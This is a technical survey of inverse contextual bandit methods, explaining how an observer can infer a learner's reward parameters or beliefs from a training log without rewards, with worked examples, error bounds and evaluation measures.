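# Inferring a learner's reward parameters from its training log: inverse contextual bandit methods and their baselines

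## Learners, training logs and the problem of unseen rewards

An inverse contextual bandit problem begins with a record of choices. An agent, human or software, made a long series of decisions and got better at them by watching how each one turned out. Somebody else later obtains the list of options the agent faced and the options it took, without the outcomes, and tries to work out what the agent was learning to value. The agent is the *learner*, the outsider is the *observer*, and the list is the *training log*. (Many papers call the learner an "expert" or "demonstrator", which is confusing when the whole point is that it starts out as a novice.)

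Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) named the problem in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, with the allocation of donor livers as their main case. The literature is still small. Hüyük and colleagues cite two earlier attempts that left out contexts, so *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) undercounts when it names their paper as the only earlier work to address the inverse bandit problem directly.

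### The contextual bandit

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler chooses among machines with unknown average payouts and learns only about the machine he plays. A contextual bandit adds a description of each machine, which changes from step to step. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applies this to choosing articles for Yahoo's front page. Each article is an *arm*, and its *context* is a list of numbers describing both the article and the visitor. For each visitor, the algorithm shows one article from a pool and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It gets no information about whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article. On a log of more than 33 million events, the paper's algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the contexts.

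In the usual model, the expected reward is linear in the features. An arm with context x yields ⟨x, θ∗⟩ on average, the sum of each feature times its weight. The weights θ∗ are the *reward parameters*, which the learner does not know at the start. The reward it receives is this average plus noise. Linearity is a strong assumption, but it speeds up learning because a click on one football article shifts the estimate for every other football article. Li and colleagues first gave each article its own weights. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) presents the version in which all arms share one θ∗, which the inverse methods build on.

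Researchers score a learner by its *regret*. At each step this is the gap between the best arm on offer and the arm the learner took, with both valued under the true parameters:

regret_t = ⟨x_best, θ∗⟩ − ⟨x_chosen, θ∗⟩

Total regret is the sum of the regret over all T steps. To keep it low, the learner has to balance taking the arm that looks best (exploiting) against trying other arms to learn more about them (exploring). Exploring probably lowers the reward at the current step, but the learner's estimates rest on limited evidence, and an arm that looks poor may have given low rewards by chance. Without exploring, the learner can get stuck on a mediocre arm, but if it never stops, it keeps giving up reward for information it no longer needs.

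Good algorithms explore less as they learn more. In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) proved that with high probability their algorithm's total regret over T steps grows no faster than d^(3/2)·√T, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The bound on average regret per step therefore shrinks roughly like 1/√T, so running the algorithm a hundred times longer cuts it about tenfold. In a training log from such a learner, the high-regret choices are therefore concentrated near the beginning.

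### How the learner updates and chooses

To exploit at all, the learner needs an estimate of θ∗. The standard tool is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The *learner's estimate* θ_t is the vector θ that minimises

Σ (r_s − ⟨x_s, θ⟩)² + λ‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all steps s before t, x_s is the context of the arm the learner took at step s, and r_s is the reward it got. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in closed form:

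θ_t = Ψ_t⁻¹ b_t, with Ψ_t = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ and b_t = Σ r_s x_s

The matrix Ψ_t records how much data the learner has on each combination of features. The vector b_t is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the features that came with it. The constant λ, which Li and colleagues set to 1, shrinks the estimate towards zero when there is little data. After every step the learner adds one term to Ψ_t and one to b_t, then recomputes the estimate.

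Two rules for turning this estimate into a choice dominate the literature. LinUCB, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, takes the arm with the highest value of

⟨x, θ_t⟩ + α √(xᵀ Ψ_t⁻¹ x)

The first part is the estimated reward and the second is the *exploration bonus*. The square root is large when the learner has seen little that resembles x. In Bayesian terms, it is the standard deviation of the learner's belief about that arm's average reward. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound. With a suitable α, the true average lies below the total of the two parts with high probability. Li and colleagues derive α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2) for an error probability of δ, or about 2.4 at δ = 0.05. They add that this value can be larger than necessary and that tuning α may increase the total reward. Engineers therefore choose α themselves in a working system, and an observer will often have to guess it.

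*Thompson sampling* explores by drawing a random parameter vector θ̃ from a normal distribution with mean θ_t and covariance α²Ψ_t⁻¹, then taking the arm with the highest ⟨x, θ̃⟩. The distribution is wide early on, so different draws often give different best arms, and it later narrows around θ_t. The learner therefore takes each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. For a single arm, the sampled score is equivalent to the LinUCB formula with the bonus multiplied by a standard normal random number, so an unfamiliar arm gets a boost on some draws and a penalty on others. An observer could see a Thompson sampler make different choices from the same data, whereas a LinUCB learner would always make the same choice, ties aside.

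Both rules assume that each reward arrives before the next decision, but rewards often arrive later. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of clinical trials, where doctors treat a group of patients, collect the results at the end and only then design the next trial, perhaps three times in all. In this setting, the learner divides its T steps into *batches*. It keeps θ_t and Ψ_t fixed within a batch and adds all the new terms at the end. With one step per batch, this is ordinary LinUCB.

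The number of batches a learner needs to match step-by-step updating depends on where the contexts come from. If they can be arbitrary, or even adversarial, Han and colleagues show that it needs on the order of √(dT) batches. If they are independent Gaussian draws, about log log(T/d²) batches are enough, and the learner doesn't need to explore deliberately because the random contexts provide enough variety. Batching helps the observer in one respect, since every choice in a batch reflects the same estimate. But the Gaussian result implies that some sensible learners have no exploration bonus, and a method that assumes one will misinterpret their choices.

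### What the observer has, and what it lacks

In the inverse problem, the observer sees what the learner sees, except for the rewards. The observer tries to estimate θ∗ from the pairs (X_t, a_t) for t = 1 to T, where X_t lists the contexts of all the available arms and a_t is the arm the learner chose.

In the ridge update, Ψ_t depends only on the contexts of the chosen arms, which are in the log, so an observer who knows λ can compute it for every step. The observer cannot compute b_t, because it contains the rewards. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, make the same observation about a learner with Gaussian beliefs. An observer who knows the prior and the noise level can work out from the learner's actions how uncertain it was about each arm, but not how good it thought each arm was, because its mean estimates depend on rewards that only the learner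 saw.

Beyond this, papers differ in what they aim to recover. Hüyük and colleagues aim to recover θ∗ and the whole sequence of the learner's beliefs. *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which treats the batched case, aims to recover θ∗ and the learner's final estimate. *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) seeks only a parameter vector that leads to choices nearly as good as those under θ∗, because many vectors rank the arms identically and the log may not distinguish them.

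### The assumption of an optimal demonstrator

Methods from the older field of *inverse reinforcement learning* use demonstrations of a task to infer a reward function that explains them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this approach with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. A recovered reward may guide an agent in situations that the expert never met.

To infer rewards from actions, the method has to assume something about how rewards lead to actions. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator's policy is optimal under the true reward (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*). This is reasonable enough in its original setting of ordinary reinforcement learning. Hüyük and colleagues point out that the agent there either knows its environment or can practise in it freely, and only its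 performance after training counts. A bandit learner's performance counts while it is still learning, and the log includes the actions it takes during that time.

Many methods relax the assumption by allowing for noise. A common form is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βR(a)), so that better actions are more likely and the constant β sets how much more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) states that this does not cover exploration, because Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to optimise and, with a fixed β, contains no learning. Exploration favours arms the learner has rarely tried, and it fades over time. Noise with a fixed β does neither, so inference based on it will treat a run of exploratory choices as evidence that the learner liked those arms. Kim and colleagues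 describe a related fault in maximum-likelihood methods, which tend to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrator did often, even where it was not optimal.

The damage this does must depend on the log. If the learner learned quickly and then ran for a long time, most of its choices are good and the old assumption is nearly true. Kong and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which there is so much poor early data that it outweighs the rest.

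### One context, two choices

A small example shows how modelling the learning can help. A learner repeatedly chooses between a sports article, which always has context (1, 0), and a science article, which always has context (0, 1). The true click rates are θ∗ = (0.6, 0.5). The learner runs LinUCB with λ = 1 and α = 1. With these contexts, the formulas depend only on counts. If an article has been shown n times and clicked c times, its estimated click rate is c/(1 + n) and its bonus is 1/√(1 + n).

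| Moment | Article | Showings so far | Clicks so far | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Sports | 8 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Early | Science | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **1.00** |
| Late | Sports | 99 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | **0.70** |
| Late | Science | 24 | 12 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

Early on, the learner shows science although its estimate favours sports. Later, given the same contexts, it shows sports. An observer who assumes every choice is optimal must conclude both that science is at least as good as sports and that sports is at least as good as science, which is possible only if they are equally good. Such pairs of choices, which Xu and colleagues call contradictory data, are common in learners' logs.

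An observer that models the learning can do better. It cannot see the clicks, but it can work out the bonuses by counting the showings. The early choice then implies that the science estimate plus 0.50 was at least the sports estimate plus 0.33, so sports led by at most 0.17. The late choice implies that the sports estimate plus 0.10 was at least the science estimate plus 0.20, so sports led by at least 0.10. The two choices that seemed contradictory now give an upper and a lower bound. If the learner's estimates had barely changed between the choices, its lead for sports would lie between 0.10 and 0.17. The true difference is 0.10, just inside this range.

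That "if" matters because each inequality constrains only the learner's estimate at that moment, and here the estimated lead rose from 0.06 to 0.12. Inferring θ∗ from these inequalities requires a model of how the estimates depend on the true parameters, and the inverse methods differ most in this model. The bounds also depend on α. An observer who wrongly assumed α = 2 would double every bonus and put the lead between 0.20 and 0.33, a range that excludes the true value.

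A single choice by a Thompson sampler gives probabilistic evidence but no firm bounds. Given the same counts and α = 1, the sampler would show science on about 46% of early draws and 30% of late ones. Those frequencies also carry information about the gap, though Petriconi and colleagues warn that they stop being informative once the learner picks one arm nearly every time.

### Who needs to read such a log

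Hüyük and colleagues want to audit medical practice. Each time a donor liver becomes available, clinicians choose among the patients on a waiting list, and their views on which features should count have changed over the decades. If policy-makers issue a guideline promoting two features over a third that clinicians used to rely on, they may want to know years later whether practice followed. The records contain the patients and the decisions but not what the clinicians thought of the results, and nobody can run experiments on transplant patients to find out. Estimated weights that change over time would show whether each feature gained the importance that the policy-makers intended. Hüyük and colleagues applied their method to American transplant records for this purpose. They caution that the weights describe how the clinicians effectively behaved and do not reveal their real intentions.

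The second case, described by Xu and colleagues, is a recommender system that keeps updating its policy while it serves users, leaving a long history of its behavior from novice to experienced. Kong and colleagues add that an observer might have little besides that history, because rewards can be delayed, private or impossible to observe. The observer may still need to check why the system prefers some items and whether it is still exploring. If the company that runs the system has the clicks, it can fit the ridge regression directly and has no inverse problem to solve. The inverse methods are therefore for outsiders, and for insiders whose outcome data have not arrived or were never stored.

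In the third case the learner is a person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a service that suggests films to someone who is still finding out what they like and tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. A system that treated the first month of viewing as settled taste would misjudge the person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect this problem to grow as personal AI assistants try to infer what people want in tasks they have not yet mastered. A person choosing films may not follow LinUCB or Thompson sampling, so the paper makes one of two much weaker assumptions: either the person's total regret grows more slowly than time, or the person chooses Boltzmann-rationally using estimates that converge to the true rewards.

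## What a training log can reveal: true rewards or the learner's own estimates

Before choosing a method, the observer has to decide whether to recover the true reward parameters θ∗, the learner's changing estimates θ_t, or only the *decision boundary*, which separates situations where one arm is better from those where another is.

A vector can meet one of these targets and miss another even in the earlier example, where the sports article had context (1, 0), the science article had (0, 1) and θ∗ was (0.6, 0.5). The vector (6, 5) is useless as an estimate of click rates, but it ranks every possible pair of articles correctly. The vector (0.9, 0.1) also ranks sports above science, but it misranks a third article, on sports science, with context (0.6, 0.6). Under θ∗ the new article is the best of the three, at 0.66. Under (0.9, 0.1) it scores 0.60, below sports at 0.90. No log of optimal choices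 between the first two articles, however long, could rule this vector out.

The right target depends on the purpose. Someone auditing transplant decisions wants to know what the clinicians believed, so θ_t matters most. Someone building a new recommender can use the decision boundary alone and score it by the reward its choices lose on new contexts. Predicting click rates requires θ∗ in the correct units, which can't be determined from choices alone.

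### Shift and scale

A learner chooses by comparing arms, so its choices contain little evidence about anything that all the arms share. Suppose every article became ten percentage points more popular. A learner that scores each article by its average reward plus a bonus would score every article 0.1 higher and choose exactly as before. In the linear model with shared parameters, the same is true of any feature that has one value for all the arms on offer, such as the visitor's age, because its weight adds the same amount to every score. The observer can therefore either take the reward of one arm as given or estimate only the differences between arms.

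The ridge learner of the previous section is a partial exception, because its penalty pulls estimates towards zero. In the early row of the sports-and-science table, adding 1 to every past reward would raise the estimate for sports (8 showings) by 8/9 but the estimate for science (3 showings) by only 3/4, which is enough to change the choice from science to sports. An observer who knew λ could therefore in principle learn something about the overall level of the rewards from the learner's choices, though the effect fades as the counts grow.

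The learner's choices alone also don't determine the scale of its rewards. A learner that always takes the best arm under θ∗ would take the same arm under 2θ∗. A Boltzmann-rational learner chooses according to the product βR, so large rewards with a small β can produce the same choices as small rewards with a large β. To fix the scale, the observer needs to know some part of the learner's rule in units of reward. For LinUCB, this is the size of the exploration bonus. For Thompson sampling, it is the spread of the learner's beliefs, which depends on its prior and the noise in the rewards. An error in either multiplies every estimated reward gap by the same factor, as the doubled bonus did in the sports-and-science example, but the ratios between gaps remain correct.

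Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. As *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* explains, any behaviour can be read as the rational pursuit of a preference, as a bias that would have appeared whatever the person wanted, or as a mixture of the two. A model of the learner rules out most of these readings, so the results below are only as reliable as that model.

### Estimating true gaps from the timing of pulls

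Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, showed that an observer with the right model can recover the true reward gaps from a single log. They note that when Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, he asked whether an observer could determine a reward function by watching an agent while it learns instead of afterwards.

Guo and colleagues study a setting without contexts. A learner chooses among K arms, and arm a gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean μ_a. The observer sees the order of the pulls and tries to estimate each arm's gap, Δ_a = μ∗ − μ_a, where μ∗ is the mean of the best arm. The gaps determine the means only up to a constant shift, so the observer is also given the value of μ∗, but not which arm has it.

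The arms are easy to rank because the learner pulls better ones more often, but the gaps between their mean rewards are harder to estimate. In theory, a good learner pulls a poor arm a number of times proportional to ln T/Δ_a² over T rounds, where Δ_a is the gap between that arm's mean reward and the best arm's. Solving for Δ_a from the pull count leaves an error that does not shrink as the log gets longer, because the constant of proportionality varies from arm to arm.

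Guo and colleagues look instead at when the learner stops pulling an arm. They consider two learners that each keep an average reward for every arm and a confidence width C(n) = √(2 ln T / n), which narrows as the number of pulls n grows.

*Successive elimination* pulls each surviving arm in turn and drops an arm once its average falls at least 2C(n) below the leader's, where n is the number of pulls the arm has received. The difference was below this threshold one round earlier, so it must have been about 2C(n) when the arm was dropped. The observer counts the arm's pulls in the log to get n and reports 2C(n) as the gap.

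The UCB learner pulls the arm with the highest average plus width, and it may return to a poor arm at any time. The observer finds the last pull of the poor arm that still has a pull of the favourite (the arm with the most pulls overall) after it. At that step the poor arm had the higher score, so the favourite's lead in average reward was at most the poor arm's width minus the favourite's. Soon afterwards the favourite had the higher score, so its lead was at least that difference. The same argument bounded the lead of sports over science, and here the observer applies it where the two bounds nearly meet.

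Suppose T = 1,000 and the learner last pulled the poor arm when that arm had 50 pulls and the favourite had 900. The widths are 0.526 and 0.124, so the learner's estimated gap is at most 0.402. At the next step the poor arm has 51 pulls and a width of 0.520, which gives a lower bound of 0.397. The reward from that last pull may have moved the arm's average by about 0.01. The observer can therefore recover the learner's estimated gap to within about 0.01. However, the learner's average over 50 rewards of 0 or 1 has a standard error of about 0.07, and that error carries over in full to the observer's estimate of the true gap.

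That imbalance is general. In their proof, Guo and colleagues show that the distance between the learner's averages and the true means accounts for nearly all of the estimator's error. They bound the expected error by a constant times

√( ln(E[N_a(T)]·√K) / E[N_a(T)] )

where N_a(T) is the number of times the learner pulls arm a in T steps. Apart from the logarithm, this is the accuracy of someone who saw all the rewards and averaged them.

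### The lower bound, and why good learners are hard to read

The matching lower bound applies to every learner and every estimator. Guo and colleagues start from any bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 and means between 1/4 and 3/4. They then construct a twin that differs only in the mean of one poor arm, by a small amount ε. An estimator that cannot tell the twins apart will miss by about ε/2 on at least one of them. Only pulls of that arm carry any evidence about which twin is the real one, and each pull carries at most (16/3)ε² of it, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence. The twins therefore remain hard to distinguish as long as ε is small compared with 1/√E[N_a(T)]. Setting ε to about 0.31/√E[N_a(T)] gives

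larger of the two expected errors ≥ (1/16) · min( 1/√E[N_a(T)], 1 )

The bound must be stated for the worse of two bandits because a fixed guess that ignores the log could happen to be exactly right for one of them. The proof doesn't depend on the rewards being hidden, so the bound also holds for an observer who sees every reward. It therefore reflects how little evidence there is about an arm. For these two kinds of learner, hiding the rewards makes estimation only slightly harder, provided the observer knows the learner's rules exactly.

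A good learner's log contains little evidence about poor arms because the learner rarely pulls them. The table compares a learner that pulls a poor arm ln T times, the rate for efficient learners, with one that keeps pulling it half the time.

| Steps T | Pulls at ln T | Lower bound | Pulls at T/2 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.024 | 500 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.017 | 500,000 | 0.00009 |

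For the efficient learner, making the log a thousand times longer lowers the bound by less than a third. Real errors will be several times larger than these values, because the constant 1/16 makes the bound loose. In the example with 50 pulls, the bound is 0.009, while the learner's standard error alone is 0.07.

The worse an arm is, the sooner a good learner drops it, so the observer knows least about the worst arms. With only two arms, regret is the gap Δ times the number of pulls of the worse arm, and the best achievable error is of order √(Δ/regret), up to logarithms. For a given gap, the observer's error therefore grows as the learner's regret falls. This hardly matters for reproducing good choices, since nobody needs the exact value of an arm that should never be chosen, but it matters a great deal for explaining how much the learner disliked something.

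High regret isn't sufficient, though; the learner's timing also has to respond to its rewards. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner that pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) steps and then commits to whichever did best. It explores far more than UCB does, but nothing in its log depends on the size of the gaps between the arms' rewards, so the observer learns only which arm did best.

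In the paper's simulations with two arms of means 1 and 0.5 and up to 5,000 steps, the squared error fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to regret. With four arms, those with the largest gaps were the hardest to estimate. The simulated learners explored more than standard UCB does, because Guo and colleagues replace ln T in the width with (T^p − 1)/p and set p to 0.15 or 0.25. At T = 5,000, setting p to 0.25 makes this term 3.5 times as large as ln T, so the learner pulls poor arms roughly 3.5 times as often. The observer's errors would be larger with a standard UCB learner.

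They also simulated a UCB learner searching for the best way to charge a battery, with battery lifetimes fitted to laboratory data and physical simulations. The observer's estimates improved as the log grew, even with 20 charging protocols. One protocol gave a similar lifetime at two temperature settings, but the observer could estimate that lifetime better at the setting where all the protocols performed about equally well (901 to 962 cycles, against 573 to 1,208 at the other), because the learner took longer to rule out the protocol there.

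All of this leaves out contexts. Guha, James and colleagues (2024), in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, extend the approach to arms with linear rewards, for a learner that discards arms in phases. They also prove a lower bound for any inverse procedure and test their method on a log built from MovieLens film ratings. Both papers need the learner's exact algorithm, though Guo and colleagues note that an observer who knows the algorithm but not the constants in its widths can still recover the gaps up to one common factor.

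### Recovering the learner's beliefs instead

Since the observer can only reach the true means through the learner's own averages, it is reasonable to infer only the learner's estimates. Petriconi and colleagues do this by inferring the *internal gap*, which at each step is the learner's current estimate for the arm it ended up pulling most (the reference arm) minus its estimate for the arm in question. These estimates may be wrong, but they drive the learner's choices. The lower bound above concerns true means and doesn't apply to these estimates.

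The method is for learners that randomise, as Thompson sampling does, whereas the estimators of Guo and colleagues are for the two learners just described, which follow fixed rules. It also needs the probability with which the learner would have taken each arm. For Thompson sampling with many arms, no simple formula connects these probabilities to the learner's beliefs. Petriconi and colleagues therefore work with a family of close relatives called v-LITE sampling, in which the learner takes arm a with probability

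q_a = v( (μ_a − κ) / σ_a )

Here μ_a and σ_a are the mean and standard deviation of the learner's belief about arm a, and v is a smooth, increasing cumulative distribution function. The constant κ makes the probabilities q_a sum to 1. If v is the normal distribution function Φ, then q_a is the probability the learner assigns to arm a's true mean being above κ.

To invert the formula, the observer applies v⁻¹ to the probabilities, which gives (μ_a − κ)/σ_a for each arm. Multiplying by σ_a leaves μ_a − κ, and subtracting one arm from another removes κ:

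gap_a = σ_ref · v⁻¹(q_ref) − σ_a · v⁻¹(q_a)

The observer can compute each σ from the pull counts, given the learner's prior and the noise variance. Those two assumptions set the scale. Petriconi and colleagues call the procedure iLITE. It recovers the gaps exactly when it is given exact probabilities from a learner of exactly this type.

Inexact probabilities are more troublesome. Suppose v = Φ and the belief widths are 0.1 for the reference arm and 0.2 for the other.

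| Probabilities (reference / other) | Recovered gap |
|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.157 |
| 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.140 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.927 |
| 0.997 / 0.003 | 0.824 |

In the first pair of rows, an error of 0.02 in the probabilities changes the gap by 0.017. In the second pair, an error of only 0.002 changes it by 0.103. Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 0 and 1 that the observer can hardly distinguish a large gap from a very large one.

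Petriconi and colleagues respond by inverting only the *relevant rounds*, in which the learner took an arm other than the reference arm and both arms had a probability of at least γ, a threshold below one half. Raising γ makes the inversion more stable but leaves fewer rounds to invert, which they call a trade-off between stability and coverage. Relevant rounds also run out as the learner settles on one arm.

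Their main error measure needs care for the same reason. It sums the errors over the relevant rounds but divides by the length of the whole log, so it falls towards zero as relevant rounds become rarer, whether or not the recovered gaps improve. Petriconi and colleagues attribute the small values in their eight-arm simulations to the shrinking set of relevant rounds. They also report the average error per relevant round, which is more informative.

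The simulations use arms with evenly spaced means and rewards with a noise variance of 1. In one test, Petriconi and colleagues ran iLITE on three learners outside the v-LITE family and gave it their exact choice probabilities. With two or four arms, errors were smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling. Maillard sampling and the third learner, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, both compute their estimates differently from the reference model. The test was easy because, with two arms and γ = 0.4, each arm's probability had to be between 0.4 and 0.6, so iLITE only had to measure gaps when the learner was almost equally likely to choose either arm. Petriconi and colleagues also dropped any run in which the learner's probabilities strayed too far from the reference model. In one setting with eight arms, this left three out of a hundred runs for Maillard sampling.

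Even for Thompson sampling, the mismatch can be considerable. With two arms and independent normal beliefs, a Thompson sampler chooses the arm with the higher estimated mean with probability Φ(gap/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where the gap is the difference between the estimated means and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the beliefs. If the choice probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, the gap is 0.117. The v-LITE inversion with Φ gives 0.157, which is about a third too large. The overestimate reaches 41% when the standard deviations are equal. With only two arms, the observer can avoid this error by using the exact formula.

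The errors from a wrong prior were less lasting. When Petriconi and colleagues gave the observer a prior variance for one arm that was between a quarter and four times the true value, the errors were largest early in the log and then generally declined as the data outweighed the prior. They were worst when the wrong variance was for the best arm, which is part of every comparison.

### Where the probabilities would come from

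A log records one choice per step, and a single choice gives very little information about the probability of making it. In the test just described, the simulation supplied the probabilities directly. In another test, Petriconi and colleagues sampled up to 500 extra choices at every step from the learner's frozen policy, which someone with only the log cannot do because it requires querying a copy of the learner.

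Estimating the probabilities from batches is more realistic. If the learner keeps its policy fixed for n steps, the share of those steps on which it took an arm estimates that arm's probability. With four arms and 20,000 steps, a standard concentration inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.094 of the truth for batches of 500, or 0.043 for batches of 2,000. The theory requires γ to be more than twice this error, so at least 0.19 or 0.09. Larger batches allow the observer to use more lopsided rounds, but with batches of 2,000 the learner updates only ten times in the whole log, and its beliefs change a lot between batches.

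If the learner updates at every step, the observer can estimate its choice probabilities by counting choices in a sliding window of recent steps. Petriconi and colleagues tried windows of 20, 50 and 100, but give no theoretical guarantee because the policy drifts while the window fills. Short windows also have large sampling error. With 20 choices, the standard error of a probability near 0.3 is about 0.10. Estimates became more accurate as the learner's policy settled, but by then fewer relevant rounds were left. They also mention, but don't develop, using maximum likelihood to fit a model of how the probabilities change over time to the whole log.

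Counting also requires the arms to stay the same. In a contextual log, the options change from step to step, so the learner's probabilities change too, even within a batch. The observer would need to model how the probabilities depend on the contexts, which is the problem the Bayesian and batched methods address directly.

### Studying a learner when the rewards are visible

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long fitted learning models to choices in bandit tasks, and what they know and don't know is nearly the reverse. They set the rewards themselves, so they have them on record. What they lack is the subject's learning rule. Zhu and Boedecker (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problem for Multi-armed Bandits via Convex Optimization*, describe the basic model, in which the subject keeps a value x for each option and updates it after every choice:

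x_new = x_old + η(βu − x_old)

The signal u is 1 if the subject took that option and received a reward, and 0 otherwise. The learning rate η is how quickly the subject replaces old experience with new, and β measures how sensitive the subject is to reward. The subject then chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(x). The researcher looks for the η and β that make the observed choices most likely.

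The parameters η and β can be told apart by how an option's value changes after its first reward. That reward raises the value from 0 to 0.6 both when η = 0.2 and β = 3 and when η = 0.6 and β = 1. If the next choice brings no reward for that option, the value falls to 0.48 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. If the rewards were hidden, β could not be determined, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the values unchanged.

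The model is still hard to fit. The influence of a past reward shrinks by a factor of 1 − η at each step, so the values contain high powers of η and the likelihood can have several local peaks. Zhu and Boedecker explain that the common practice of searching from many starting points relies on luck to succeed, while Monte Carlo methods are more reliable but slow. Their method first requires only that older rewards never count for more than newer ones, which makes the problem convex. It then looks for the η and β that come closest to the solution. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* extends the approach to more models and reports accuracy comparable to the best existing methods in much less computing time.

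A record of payments shows what a subject received but not how much the subject cared about it. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, experimenters often get around this by assuming they know what subjects want, for instance that student volunteers are trying to earn as much money as possible.

### Helping a person who is still learning

An observer who can intervene is in a better position than one who only reads the log. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who doesn't yet know what they like. At each step, the person suggests an arm to the robot, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the person observes the reward.

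Chan and colleagues also consider a person who plays "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating the last arm if it paid 1 and switching to a random other arm if it paid 0. Without help, the person never settles on one arm, so regret grows in proportion to time. But anyone who knows the rule can infer each reward from the person's next suggestion. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can therefore steer the person to the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit problem, as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 steps, the assisted player had a regret of 3.5, against 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy. A passive observer who knows the rule could also recover every reward except the last from the person's log. Because the person keeps sampling the poor arms, the observer could then estimate every arm's mean by averaging.

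The robot can also avoid the shortage of evidence about poor arms, since it decides how often the person tries them. In one variant, the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. The trained robots first pulled the arms evenly to give the person some experience, then watched what the person chose, and finally pulled the arm the person seemed to prefer.

Chan and colleagues also tested passive inference, using simulated learners instead of people. They computed the probability density an observer would place on the true rewards after seeing just five choices. The observer used either the correct model of the learner or a model in which the learner already knew the rewards and made occasional random mistakes. The table gives the logarithm of the density. The prior scores 0, so a negative number means the observer would have done better to ignore the choices.

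| Learner | Correct learner model | Assumed near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with random exploration | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit (a noisy UCB) | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index (optimal for discounted rewards) | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The correct model did best every time, but for Thompson sampling and the noisy UCB learner it barely improved on the prior, because five choices from a heavily randomised learner carry very little information. Someone who knew the rewards scored 1.55 under the near-optimal model, higher than any of the learners. That person's choices show almost at once which arm is best, but further choices would never show how bad the other arms are.

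The correct model of the learner is also the hardest thing to obtain. When Chan and colleagues paired the greedy learner with a robot trained to help it, the learner gained 2.13 in total reward over the 50 steps. The same learner lost 2.18 with a robot trained for a Thompson sampler and 3.95 with one trained for a near-optimal person. Some wrong models still helped. The robot trained for the greedy learner helped all four suboptimal learners, and the noisy UCB learner gained 1.28 with the robot trained for a near-optimal person. Nothing in the theory predicts which wrong models will help, and Chan and colleagues conclude that the next step should be research into how people learn.

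## Choosing a measure of recovery

A recovered vector θ̂ can do well on one measure and badly on another because the measures have different targets. Hüyük and colleagues use the first three measures in the table, Xu and colleagues use the next three, and Kong and colleagues use the last.

| Measure | Definition | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error | ‖θ̂ − θ∗‖₁, the sum of the absolute errors in the weights | θ∗, including its scale |
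| Belief error | average over t of ‖θ̂_t − θ_t‖₁ | the learner's estimate at every step |
| KL distance | average over t of Σ_a π_t(a) ln(π_t(a)/π̂_t(a)) | the learner's choice probabilities |
| Online train log fitness (OL-Fitness) | share of logged choices repeated by a learner retrained on θ̂ | θ∗, through its effect on this learner |
| Batch test log fitness (BT-Fitness) | share of new steps on which θ̂ and the learner's final policy pick the same arm | the learner's final decision boundary |
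| Batch-test average reward | average reward from the arms that θ̂ picks on new steps | the value of the choices |
| Predictive regret | expected value of ⟨x_best, θ∗⟩ − ⟨x_picked, θ∗⟩ on new contexts | the decision boundary of θ∗, weighted by the cost of mistakes |

Here θ̂_t is the recovered version of the learner's estimate at step t. The learner takes arm a with probability π_t(a), and π̂_t(a) is the recovered probability. The KL distance has its usual form.

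### Errors in the weights

The reward error covers every weight, including any that never affect a choice. It also depends on the units of the features. Recording a patient's age in months instead of years divides both the true weight on age and any error in its estimate by twelve.

A reward error is hard to interpret without a baseline. Hüyük and colleagues include a guess that ignores the log and gives each of their eight features a weight of −1/8. Its error is 0.477, so a method with a larger error has done worse than a guess that uses no data.

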